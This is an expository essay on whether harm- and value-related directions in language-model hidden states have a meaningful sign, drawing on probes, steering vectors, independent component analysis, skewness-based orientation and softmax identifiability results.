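# Do value-related directions in language models have an intrinsic orientation?

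## What it means for a direction to have an orientation

Large language models turn text into long lists of numbers before they produce an answer, and researchers can interpret some of the information in these lists. A property of the text, such as a request being harmful or a review being favourable, often corresponds to a direction in the space of all such lists, so that texts with more of the property lie further along it. Papers on the subject describe moving a model "towards" or "away from" harmfulness, positive and negative ends, and features for good and for bad. Describing directions this way assumes that their two ends differ and that there is a fact about which is which. That may be true, but the plus and minus signs could also be an artefact of how somebody wrote the measurement down, and it takes some care to tell which is the case.

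### Hidden states and the tools that read them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an output from the hidden state and adds it to that state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's embedding (the vector with which the model first encodes it) plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, a matrix turns the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give each token's probability of coming next.

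The linear representation hypothesis holds that different pieces of information occupy different directions, which is natural to assume because layers communicate by adding vectors. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that might represent furriness as one direction, so that an input scores high or low along it. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists features with other shapes, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. A circle has no ends, so the question of orientation arises only for features that a line describes well.

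Researchers find and use these lines with three main tools. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers train it on hidden states they have labelled, for instance as harmful or harmless.

A steering vector changes a model's hidden state when it is added to it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, write this as h + αv, where h is the hidden state, v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength. Researchers usually compute v from contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ in the concept under study and ideally in nothing else. They average the hidden states for each side of the pairs and subtract one average from the other, which gives a difference-in-means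 vector.

Both recipes need labels, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. *From Stories to Features* (2026) contrasts the two approaches on this point. An SAE is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each unit of the SAE, with its activation and its dictionary vector, is called a latent. Researchers work out what a latent stands for after training, often by looking at the texts that activate it.

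### One line, two vectors

Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates and averaged (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless prompts. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (2, 0), and subtracting in the other order gives (−2, 0). Both vectors lie along the same horizontal line, and either describes it equally well.

An *axis* is such a line, on which v and −v count as the same thing. A *direction* is an axis with one of its two ends chosen, so that v and −v are different. Each end is a *pole*, and *orientation* is whatever distinguishes one pole from the other. The literature uses these words more loosely. Venkatesh and Kurapath count v and cv as the same direction for any nonzero c, including negative values, because a change in α makes up for the change in v, so their "direction" is an axis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*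 (2026) relies on the stricter sense. It splits a hidden state into a part along a feature's direction and a part at right angles to it, and defines the feature's strength as the signed length of the first part. In the example, (3, 1) is three steps along (1, 0) plus the remainder (0, 1), so the average harmful prompt has strength 3 and the average harmless one has strength 1. Measured along (−1, 0), the strengths become −3 and −1, so a higher value now indicates a more harmless prompt.

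(Both strengths were positive the first time. The boundary between the classes lies halfway, at 2, and zero has no special standing. Where to put the zero and which pole to call positive are separate choices, and it is easy to confuse them.)

The choice of pole doesn't change any prediction made with these numbers. A probe along (1, 0) that labels a prompt harmful if its score exceeds 2 agrees on every prompt with a probe along (−1, 0) that does so if the score falls below −2. In steering, adding (2, 0) with α = 1 and adding (−2, 0) with α = −1 both move the harmless average to (3, 1). A choice of positive pole is a *sign convention* if reversing it throughout would change no prediction. The reversal has to be consistent because reversing v but not α moves the harmless average to (−1, 1), which is a different intervention on the model and may have different effects.

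### Four questions in one

"Does this direction have an orientation?" can mean at least four things, and a yes to one of them settles little about the rest.

Asking whether a direction has an orientation can mean asking whether the signs of its coordinates matter, such as whether the harmful average has a 3 or a −3 in its first place. Elhage and colleagues observe that the residual stream has no "privileged basis". In the simplified transformers they analyse, one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. A half-turn, which would change the 3 to a −3, is one such rotation. Sweeney (2026) points out in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that even the numbering of coordinates can differ between models that compute the same function, so coordinate 17 in one can be minus coordinate 203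 in another. The table compares a half-turn of the model's coordinates with a reversal of the researcher's vector alone.

| | As first written | Researcher reverses v | Half-turn of the model's coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful average | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| Harmless average | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Vector v | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Strength of harmful average along v | 3 | −3 | 3 |
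| Strength of harmless average along v | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Distance between the averages | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| v runs towards | harmless to harmful | harmful to harmless | harmless to harmful |

The vector (−2, 0) appears in both of the right-hand columns, but it runs from harmless to harmful in one and from harmful to harmless in the other. We therefore can't tell which pole a list of numbers points toward without knowing the model and coordinates it belongs to. The half-turn changes the sign of every coordinate, yet the direction still runs from harmless to harmful. So even if the signs of the coordinates are meaningless, that would not show that the poles are alike.

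The person who computes a difference-in-means vector chooses which pole is positive. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) defines a concept's direction as the average of the positive class minus the average of the negative class, and gives valid, plausible and harmless as examples of positive classes. Under this definition, the vector for harm points towards the harmless pole. A researcher building a detector for dangerous requests would probably subtract the other way. The paper sorts its examples by the labels that the model predicts, even where the true labels differ, so the model's predictions affect which examples fall into each class but not which class comes first in the subtraction.

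Someone might instead ask whether the data look different at the two poles without labels. For simplicity, suppose that ninety of a hundred unlabelled prompts lie at 1 on the horizontal axis and ten lie at 3. The mean is 1.2, and the average cubed deviation from the mean is 0.576, or −0.576 if the axis is reversed. This figure measures how lopsided the data are, with most prompts near one end and a few far out towards the other. A rule such as "call the end with fewer prompts positive" uses no labels and picks the same pole whichever way the axis was first drawn. With fifty prompts at each point, the figure is zero and the rule can't pick a pole. With ninety harmful prompts and ten harmless ones, the rule calls the harmless end positive. The lopsidedness may therefore depend on both the model and the choice of prompts, and one has to check which of them produced it.

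Finally, the poles might act differently on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath approximate the effect of a small push as αJv, where J is a matrix that records how much each next-token score responds to a small change in each coordinate of the hidden state. Replacing v with −v gives −αJv, an effect of the same size in the opposite direction. This difference in sign is enough to tell the poles apart. If a push towards one pole raises the score of "Sorry" and a push towards the other lowers it, no redescription of the model's internals can swap the poles, because "Sorry" is the same token under any description. One pole might also change the output a lot while the other barely changes it. Detecting this stronger asymmetry requires larger pushes, because the linear approximation always gives the two poles effects of equal size.

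Lee and colleagues make a related distinction between whether a representation has formed, meaning that a linear map can read the feature from the hidden state, and whether the model's later computation uses it. Lopsided data are evidence only about formation. Testing use requires an intervention, because a pole could be conspicuous in the data without affecting the rest of the network.

### A test for what is intrinsic

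Physicists have long had a standard for separating features of the world from features of a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003) quotes the mathematician Hermann Weyl's version, "objectivity means invariance", so what is objective stays the same under all permitted changes of viewpoint. For a language model, the permitted changes are changes of description that leave its next-token probabilities the same for every input. A property is *intrinsic* if it stays the same under all of these changes.

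Philosophers dispute how much a symmetry lets us infer about reality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dasgupta defends an inference of this kind, and Roberts argues that it is not valid in general. This section uses the standard only for a modest claim. The computer does store a 3 at a definite place in its memory, but if replacing it with −3, and making matching changes elsewhere, would leave every output the same, then the plus sign explains nothing about what the model does.

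Temperature illustrates this standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* warns against thinking that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of that scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the readings are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. The ratio depends on the scale, but the hotter object has the higher reading on both. Even if a thermometer's numbers fell as temperature rose, heat would still flow from the hotter body to the colder one. People choose the zero, the unit and which end gets the larger numbers, but these choices don't affect which of two bodies is hotter.

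Electric charge is a slightly different case. Benjamin Franklin called the charge that glass acquires when rubbed with silk "positive", which made the electron's charge negative. If he had called it "negative" instead, every experiment would still have come out the same. The force between two charges is proportional to their product, which doesn't change when both signs are reversed, so like charges would still repel and unlike charges would still attract. Swapping the names also wouldn't change the particles themselves. Electrons would still carry one kind of charge, and the much heavier protons would carry the other.

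One can explain which end of a temperature scale is hot without pointing to an example, because heat flows from hot to cold. With charge, one can tell from the force law whether two charges are of the same kind, but to specify which kind, one has to point to a sample, such as the glass rod or the electron. An axis with perfectly symmetrical data is like charge in this respect. One can tell whether two prompts lie on the same side of the middle, but one needs a labelled prompt to tell which side is the harmful one.

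A statistical model is strictly identifiable if different parameter settings always predict different data, so that enough data would single out one setting. Models with hidden variables are often not identifiable in this sense, so *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) groups together all the settings that predict the same data. Its example is probabilistic principal component analysis, which summarises data with a few hidden variables. The data determine those variables only up to a rotation, because the bell-shaped distribution the model assumes for them looks the same from every angle.

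*Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) gives a general definition of identifiability. A method identifies the hidden variables *up to A*, where A is a set of reversible transformations, if what it recovers equals the true variables after some transformation in A. If A contains only "leave unchanged" and "multiply by −1", the variables are identifiable up to sign, which means the data determine the axis but not which end is positive.

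Such a guarantee is useful only if A is small. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) illustrates this with linear independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals but does not determine their order or scale, including their sign. Relations between hidden variables can still be determined when their coordinates cannot. Syrota and colleagues identify distances and angles among the hidden variables rather than the variables themselves. Similarly, the distance between the two averages is 2 in every column of the table.

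A direction's orientation can be intrinsic to a model without being identifiable from a particular data set. For example, a balanced, unlabelled collection of hidden states may not determine which pole is which, even though the two poles push the output in opposite ways.

### Why it matters for "good" and "bad" features

The word "negative" means both "less than zero" and "bad", and the two meanings are easy to confuse when discussing valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant, good or bad, a model represents something as being. Suppose a description of torture scores −4 on a valence axis. The minus sign depends only on the order in which the researcher subtracted, and the opposite order would have given 4. With either order, the researcher could still discover that the description falls on the same side as insults and far from compliments, or that pushing hidden states to that side makes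 the model's replies gloomier.

Every vector also has a negative, even if that negative represents nothing in the model. If a strength of 3 means very furry, a strength of −3 might mean scaly, bald, or nothing in particular. Similarly, the pole opposite "harmful" could represent kindness, the absence of harm, or an unrelated topic that the harmless prompts happened to share, and subtraction alone can't determine which.

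Mistakes about sign can also do damage. Suppose a safety team builds an alarm and a steering vector for the model in the first column of the table, then uses both unchanged on the half-turned model in the last column. The alarm triggers when the first coordinate exceeds 2. In the half-turned model, that coordinate is −3 for the harmful average and −1 for the harmless average, so the alarm triggers for neither. The steering vector (−2, 0), meant to move prompts away from harm, moves the harmful average from (−3, −1) to (−5, −1), further from the harmless prompts.

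## Why independent component analysis finds an axis but not its sign

If ninety prompts lie at one end of an axis and ten at the other, a rule could tell the ends apart without using the labels. But that example assumed the axis was already known. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for axes in unlabelled data but does not determine their signs. An extra rule can assign a sign to many of these axes, but identifying what the rule responds to takes some care.

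### What the recordings leave open

Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, illustrates the method with two loudspeakers that play different music in one room. Two microphones each pick up a mixture, and the task is to recover both pieces from the recordings alone. The model is

x = As,

where s lists what the loudspeakers (the *sources*) emit at a given moment, x lists what the microphones pick up, and A is the *mixing matrix*. Each column of A belongs to one source and gives its strength at each microphone. Both A and s are unknown. The method assumes that the sources are statistically independent, so that the value of one carries no information about the value of the other.

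Suppose the first source has the value 2 at some moment and its column is (3, 1). It adds 2 × (3, 1) = (6, 2) to the recordings. A source with the value −2 and the column (−3, −1) would also add (6, 2). Flipping the sign of the source at every moment, along with the sign of its column, therefore leaves every recording unchanged. This matters little for music, since an inverted waveform sounds the same. Doubling a source while halving its column, or listing the sources in another order, also leaves the recordings unchanged. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) illustrates these ambiguities of sign, scale and order, and sets the scale arbitrarily.

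Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that if at most one source is Gaussian, meaning that its values follow a bell curve, the data determine every source's axis and leave open only the sources' order, scale and sign. In Forré's statement of the theorem, if two invertible mixing matrices A₁ and A₂ explain the same data, each with its own set of independent sources, then A₂ = A₁PΛ, where P reorders the columns and Λ multiplies each column by some nonzero number. Researchers usually fix the scale by giving every source a variance of 1. Multiplying a source by λ multiplies its variance by λ², so λ can still be either 1 or −1. A model with 300 sources therefore has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of signs, all of which fit the data equally well.

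If two sources were Gaussian, their rotation would also be undetermined, as in probabilistic principal component analysis. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, describe this as an old problem in statistics that non-Gaussian sources solve.

ICA algorithms rely on the fact that mixtures of independent variables tend to look more bell-shaped than the variables themselves. The algorithm first "whitens" the data, which makes its variance 1 in every direction, and then rotates it until the coordinates look as little like bell curves as possible. FastICA, a common algorithm, often scores each coordinate u with the function log cosh(u), which has the same value at u and −u (about 1.325 at both 2 and −2). An axis and its reverse therefore get the same score, and which one the program returns depends on incidental details such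 as where the search started.

### Principal components and nonlinear mixtures

Principal component analysis (PCA) has the same ambiguity for a simpler reason. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found. Variance is an average of squares, so the data vary as much along −v as along any direction v. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2008), in *Resolving the sign ambiguity in the singular value decomposition*, call this an "intrinsic sign indeterminacy" and warn that it can significantly affect the conclusions people draw.

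Software has to output one of the two vectors, and the rule for selecting it varies between programs. According to the documentation page *Truncated SVD*, the Python library scikit-learn makes the entry with the largest absolute value positive. If the entries are the coordinates of the direction itself, this rule fails under the half-turn of a model's coordinates described earlier, because it would give (2, 0) for both models even though that vector points towards opposite poles in each. Bro (2026), in *Sign correction in SVD and PCA*, prefers the direction in which most of the data vectors point. The half-turn moves the data along with the direction, so Bro's rule gives the same pole before and after.

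If the mixing can be any nonlinear function, independence alone doesn't determine the axes, let alone their signs. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that there are then always infinitely many solutions, which differ by more than the order, scale and sign left open in the linear case. For example, suppose we replace each person's weight with their weight percentile among people of the same height. The percentiles are spread evenly at every height, so they are independent of height, and height and percentile together still determine weight. Height therefore qualifies as an independent source. But if we instead replaced height with the height percentile among people of the same weight, weight would qualify. Later methods therefore need extra information, such as a class label or the order of events in time.

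Nonlinear models also allow arbitrary stretching of each source's scale, which can change how lopsided its distribution is. Incomes, for example, have a long upper tail, but their logarithms may not. Orienting an axis by its lopsidedness therefore depends on the model being linear.

### When a flip changes the distribution

A source that takes the values +1 and −1 with equal probability has the same distribution after its sign is flipped. Every statistic of that distribution is therefore the same for the source and its reverse, so no rule that uses only such statistics can distinguish them.

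A source that takes the value 3 with probability 0.1 and −1/3 with probability 0.9 has mean 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 and variance 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. This is the earlier example of ninety harmless and ten harmful prompts, after subtracting the mean of 1.2 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.6. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, the skewness is the average of its cubed values, which here is 2.7 − 0.03, or about 2.67. Flipping the sign of the source changes the skewness to about −2.67. The rule "choose the sign that makes the skewness positive" therefore always puts the rare value at 3, whichever sign the algorithm first gave the source.

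This doesn't contradict Comon's theorem. The theorem allows the sources almost any shape, so a description in which the long tail points up and one in which it points down both fit the data. The data do show that the two ends differ and which of them has the long tail. Calling that end positive is a convention unless there is an independent reason to think that the true source has a positive tail.

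Skewness can also miss an asymmetry. Take a source that equals −2 with probability 0.4, 1 with probability 0.5 and 3 with probability 0.1. Its mean and skewness are both zero, but it is not symmetric. The average of its fifth powers is 12, so a rule based on fifth powers would orient it towards the 3. Every asymmetric source has some rule of this kind. Forré proves that a distribution is symmetric about zero exactly when its characteristic function, the average of e^(itx), is real for every t. The imaginary part is the average of sin(tx), which changes sign when the source is flipped. For an asymmetric source, this average is nonzero at some t, so its sign there can orient the source.

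But the rules can disagree. Ninety in a hundred observations of the two-valued source lie on the −1/3 side, so counting observations would make the common value positive, while using skewness would make the rare one positive. Bro's description measures the majority by adding up the signed projections, but that sum is zero for any data with mean zero (here, 10 × 3 − 90 × 1/3 = 0). The ICA model gives no reason to prefer one of these rules over another.

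### Skewness in word embeddings

Researchers have used the skewness rule most often on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied FastICA to 300-dimensional embeddings of English words. They note that the sign and order of the resulting axes are arbitrary, so they flip each axis to give it positive skewness and sort the axes from most to least skewed.

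Each axis takes its name from the word with the highest value on it. One axis, with high values for "dishes", "meat" and "noodles", becomes [dishes], and another, with high values for "cars" and "ferrari", becomes [cars]. A word's meaning is then roughly a sum of a few such axes. "Ferrari" is [cars] plus [italian], and "kurosawa" is [film] plus [japanese]. On this reading, only the positive pole has a meaning of its own. The opposite pole of [cars] contains the many words that have nothing to do with cars, rather than representing a contrasting concept such as bicycles or the absence of cars.

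Their test of interpretability is one-sided in the same way. It takes the top five words on an axis, adds an intruder from the bottom half of that axis, and compares the intruder's distance from the top words with the top words' distance from each other. The average ratio was 1.57 for ICA and 1.13 for PCA. This is good evidence that the positive poles are coherent, but it doesn't show whether the negative poles represent anything.

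Comparing languages is a better test of the skewness rule itself. Yamagiwa and colleagues took separately trained embeddings for seven languages, with 50,000 words in each, then ran ICA and set the signs by skewness within each language. Only then did they use translation pairs to match the axes, which they could reorder but not flip. A strong positive correlation between an English and a Spanish axis therefore requires that the skewness rule gave both axes the same orientation. Among the hundred best-matched axes, the matched pairs had clearly positive correlations and most other pairs had correlations near zero. Axes for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals all matched across the languages.

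The rule does better than choosing signs at random, which would have given about half of the shared axes strong negative correlations. It is harder to say how often the rule fails, because the matching started from the highest correlations and worked down. A shared axis with opposite signs in two languages would have gone unmatched instead of showing up as a conflict. The successes also have a mundane explanation. The rule gives consistent signs whenever the same end of an axis is rare in each language, and in every language only a small fraction of the words are about ships.

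Skewness varies a good deal across the axes. The median was 1.01 in Hindi and 1.84 in English, which is about the skewness of a two-valued source whose rarer value has probability 0.16.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2024), in *Axis Tour*, keep the rule and rely on it more heavily. They arrange the axes so that neighbours have similar meanings, with [russian] next to [czech], for example, and then merge neighbouring axes by adding them with positive weights that increase with skewness. The result depends on the signs. Adding [russian] and [czech] gives an axis on which words connected with either country score high, but if one of them were flipped, the sum would contrast the two countries. They take a large skewness to indicate that an axis has a distinctive meaning, and they found a rank correlation of 0.43 between an axis's skewness and its similarity to its neighbours. One of their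 baselines flips the signs at random but also shuffles the order of the axes, so it doesn't test the rule separately. Flipping an axis for all words also leaves the distances and angles between them unchanged, so tasks that depend on those can't show whether the signs were well chosen.

Liu and Han (2026) do not use the rule in *ICA Lens*. They ran ICA on a million hidden states at each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They let each side of an axis have its own label because the directions are "identifiable only up to sign". For each of 150 randomly sampled axes, they labelled the side with the single strongest example, and 142 of these labels were usable.

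That side was often the negative one. An axis in GPT-2 that responds to the word "after" scored −22.7 at that word in "The puppy ran after the ball", and +1.5 at "through" when "through" replaced "after". The minus sign has no significance here. When Liu and Han train probes on these scores, they split each score s into two non-negative numbers, max(s, 0) and max(−s, 0), so that a probe can use either side without treating it as the opposite of the other.

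One of their labels especially relevant to values is "Follow, violate rules", which describes one side of an axis in the Qwen model. A second annotator tested the label with new prompts, gave it full marks and reworded it as "rule compliance/violation language". Following rules and breaking them fall on the same side, so the axis seems to separate text about rules from text about other things. If text about rules is the rare kind, the skewness rule would make that side positive, but the sign would not distinguish following rules from breaking them.

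### Does skewness give harmfulness a canonical direction?

One could still hope that skewness gives harmfulness a direction that nobody has to choose. The argument would go like this:

1. Harmfulness lies along one axis of a model's hidden states, and a method such as ICA can find that axis without labels.
2. Texts are lopsided along the axis, with most of them near one end and a few far out towards the other.
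3. The skewness rule picks the same pole whichever way the axis was first drawn.
4. The pole it picks is the harmful one.
5. It would pick that pole for any reasonable collection of texts.

If all of this were true, "towards harmfulness" would be a canonical direction in much the same way as "towards the hotter body" is.

The invariance claimed in the third premise holds, which makes the argument attractive. Many collections of texts are plausibly lopsided along the axis, given how skewed most ICA axes are. It is less certain that ICA would find a harmfulness axis at all, because ICA looks for independent sources and harmfulness is unlikely to be independent of topic, tone and the form of the request. The Qwen axis suggests that ICA may find an axis that tracks a topic rather than an evaluation.

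The main objection is to the last two premises. Skewness favours the rarer pole, whether or not that pole is harmful. For a two-valued axis where a share p of the texts is harmful, the skewness in the direction from harmless to harmful is (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)).

| Share of harmful texts | Skewness from harmless to harmful | Pole the rule calls positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.85 | harmful |
| 10% | 2.67 | harmful |
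| 40% | 0.41 | harmful |
| 50% | 0 | neither |
| 60% | −0.41 | harmless |
| 90% | −2.67 | harmless |

The model and its axis could be identical in every row. Only the researcher's choice of texts differs, and that choice reverses the result. Researchers often study such axes with contrast pairs, which match each harmful text with a harmless one. These pairs fall in the 50% row by design, so the rule may not determine a sign for them.

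The same thing happens in a more realistic model where each group of texts forms a cloud instead of a point. Radojičić, Nordhausen and Virta (2025), in *Unsupervised linear discrimination using skewness*, study two bell-shaped clouds with the same spread but different centres μ₁ and μ₂, which contain shares α₁ and α₂ of the data. With labels, the best direction for telling the clouds apart is θ = Σ⁻¹(μ₂ − μ₁), where Σ is the covariance matrix within each cloud. They show that one can compute this direction from the skewness of the unlabelled data. Their simplest coordinate-independent estimator comes out as

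βγτ/(1 + βτ)² × θ,

with β = α₁α₂, γ = α₁ − α₂ and τ the squared distance between the centres, measured in standard deviations. Everything in the multiplier is positive except γ, which has the sign of α₁ − α₂. The estimate therefore runs towards the second cloud if that cloud is the smaller one, and towards the first if the first is smaller. With equal clouds the multiplier is zero, and Radojičić and colleagues exclude that case from the start.

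When the mixture is nearly balanced, the rule can't reliably give the sign, and skewness also becomes a poor guide to the axis. For centres three standard deviations apart, the paper's formulas give the best skewness-based estimators about 3 times the variance of a method that uses labels when the split is 90 to 10, and about 44 times when it is 60 to 40. Kurtosis, which uses fourth powers, can find the axis even in a balanced mixture, but only up to sign, because a number and its negative have the same fourth power.

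(The equal spreads matter. Suppose half the texts are harmless and all lie at −1, while the harmful half is split evenly between 0 and 2. The skewness is then about 0.82 towards the harmful pole, although the groups are the same size. Here the rule has picked the more varied group. If the harmless texts were the varied ones, it would pick them.)

A defender of the argument could reply that the collection of texts needn't be arbitrary, because one could always use the model's training text. If harmful text is a small minority there, the rule will make the axis point toward harm. This does give the sign a fixed meaning, as a relation between a model and its training data, but one still has to decide how to weight the text. For their English embeddings, Yamagiwa and colleagues sampled words in proportion to their frequency after trying other weightings, whereas for the seven languages they used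 vocabularies with each word counted once. A chat model also trains on more than one collection, and if its later safety training consists mostly of harmful requests, the two collections could give opposite signs.

The other difficulty is that even a fixed collection of texts gives the rare pole rather than the bad one. Suppose that 90% of texts are neutral and lie at 0 on an axis from cruelty to kindness, with 6% at the cruel end and 4% at the kind end, equally far out. The skewness is about 0.45 towards cruelty. If the 6% and 4% were swapped, it would be about 0.45 towards kindness, though hardly anyone would say that the meaning of the axis had changed. Sparse autoencoders acquire a similar bias towards rare things through a different mechanism.

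The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than intended. On a given collection of texts, skewness can distinguish the two poles of an axis and reproducibly single out one of them. Somebody still has to look at the texts to determine whether that pole is the harmful one.

When the sign needs a specific meaning, ICA users tend to set it using information from outside the decomposition. *Estimation of the Cyclopean Eye from Binocular Free Visual Explorations* (2026) uses ICA to separate the movement that a person's two eyes share from the rest of an eye-tracking recording. The shared component can come out inverted, so the method flips it if necessary so that it correlates positively with the recorded positions of the left and right eyes. A positive value then means a gaze in a known direction, even if the person rarely looked that way. In a language model, the probabilities that the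 model computes for particular words from its hidden states could serve as a similar reference for the sign.

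## What next-token prediction fixes about a concept's direction

Words can serve as a reference for the sign because the last step of a language model, which turns a hidden state into a probability for every token, is simple enough to analyse exactly. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write this step (in different letters) as

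P(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

In this formula, called the softmax, x is the text so far, y is a candidate for the next token, and the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. The *context vector* f(x) is the last layer's output hidden state, and the *token vector* g(y) is a list of numbers the model has learned for y. The dot product f(x)·g(y) multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results.

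### What the softmax ignores

If we divide the probability of token a by that of token b, the sum cancels. The logarithm of the ratio, called the log-odds of a over b, is f·(g(a) − g(b)). Suppose f = (2, 1) and g("harmful") − g("safe") = (1, 0). The log-odds are then 2, which makes "harmful" about 7.4 times as likely as "safe" to come next.

For any invertible matrix A, we can replace every token vector g with Ag and every context vector f with A⁻ᵀf, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. Every prediction stays the same because (A⁻ᵀf)·(Ag) = f·g. If A is −I, this multiplies every vector by −1. The context vector becomes (−2, −1), the difference becomes (−1, 0), and the log-odds are still 2.

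The matrix can also be something other than a reversal or a rotation, such as the shear A = [1 0; 1 1] (rows separated by a semicolon). The table compares these changes with a researcher's decision to subtract in the other order.

| | As first written | All vectors reversed | Sheared | Researcher subtracts the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context vector f | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
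| Difference vector u | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| f·u | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Angle between f and u | 27° | 27° | 0° | 153° |
| Log-odds of "harmful" over "safe" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom row never changes. In the last column, f·u has become the log-odds of "safe" over "harmful", which were −2 all along.

Adding the same vector b to every token vector also leaves the softmax output unchanged, because it adds the same amount, f·b, to every score. Only differences between token vectors affect the output. Suppose g("harmful") is (3, 0) and g("safe") is (2, 0), which point in the same direction. Subtracting (2.5, 0) from every token vector changes these to (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), which point in opposite directions, but the model's predictions stay the same. Checking whether two words' token vectors point in opposite directions therefore can't show whether the model treats the words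 as opposites.

Next-token prediction doesn't fix the angle between two concepts either. If the difference for "rude" minus "polite" is (0, 1), it is at right angles to the one for harm. The shear in the table reduces this angle to 45°, while the shear with −1 in place of the lower-left 1 increases it to 135°. Park and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason to expect calculations with ordinary angles to be meaningful. But if one difference is 3 or −3 times another, it remains that same multiple after any such change. The predictions therefore fix whether two differences on the same axis point the same way.

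### Models that make the same predictions

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two models agree on every prediction, an invertible matrix turns one model's context vectors into the other's. This holds if the models' vectors have the same number of coordinates and their token vectors are varied enough.

The proof uses log-odds, which agree for every pair of tokens if the predictions agree. Let M be the number of coordinates, and choose M pairs whose difference vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. For a given text, the M log-odds give M linear equations in the M coordinates of its context vector, and these equations have exactly one solution. In the example, the pairs with differences (1, 0) and (0, 1) have log-odds 2 and 1, so the context vector must be (2, 1). The other model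 has the same log-odds but different token vectors. If the differences are the columns of L in one model and L′ in the other, then Lᵀf = L′ᵀf′, so f = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀf′. The matrix L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ is the same for every text.

A context vector is therefore a list of log-odds, written in coordinates that depend on the token vectors. The diversity condition requires that enough independent pairs exist. This takes at least M + 1 tokens, which a language model easily has. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens, while its vectors have on the order of thousands of coordinates (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*).

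This is a weaker guarantee than Comon's theorem gives for independent component analysis, which leaves open only the order, scale and sign of the axes. Here A can be any invertible matrix, so the predictions don't determine a set of axes that could then be given signs. However, "harmful" is the same token in both models and can be used to fix the sign in each, whereas in the loudspeaker example nothing outside the recordings indicated a source's sign.

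*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) drops the diversity condition and allows the two models to have different numbers of coordinates. Suppose that context vectors have a third coordinate, but every difference between token vectors has a zero there. The third coordinate then contributes nothing to any log-odds, so scrambling it in any way, linear or not, would not change a prediction. The paper proves that two models make the same predictions exactly when invertible linear maps connect the parts of their vectors that do contribute. The third coordinate might still separate harmful texts from harmless ones in a probe, even though moving a context vector along it would not change the model's predictions.

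The title refers to a consequence of this theorem. Under suitable conditions, a linear property holds in either all or none of the models that make the same predictions. One such property concerns questions appended to a text, such as "Is the text written in English?". In some models, the context vector for the text plus the question may be a linear function of the vector for the text alone, up to an added constant and at least in the part that affects the answer. A linear probe on the text alone can then give the odds of "yes" over "no" that the model would produce if asked the question. If one model has this property, and the property involves only the parts of the vectors that contribute to predictions, then every model with the same predictions has it. The probe also has a sign, since higher values mean "yes", but the sign depends on which question is asked. Asking "Is this request safe?"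 instead of "Is this request harmful?" would presumably give a probe that points in roughly the opposite direction.

Marconato and colleagues show that, within the contributing part, the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when the log-odds of the first pair are a fixed multiple β of the log-odds of the second in every context. β can be negative, so parallel differences may point in opposite directions. The probabilities determine the sign of β, so all models with the same predictions must agree on whether the two differences point the same way or opposite ways.

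These theorems require exactly equal predictions, which two separately trained models never quite achieve. Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal predictions are not enough. They start with a model whose token vectors all have the same length, then build a second by shuffling those vectors among the tokens and moving the context vectors to match. As the common length grows, both models put almost all their probability on the same token for each text, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the gap between their predictions, shrinks to zero. Changing the length doesn't change either model's context vectors, and no linear map connects the two sets. This is possible because the divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens. Two models can therefore have a small divergence and still give different odds between, say, "harmful" and "safe" wherever neither word is likely.

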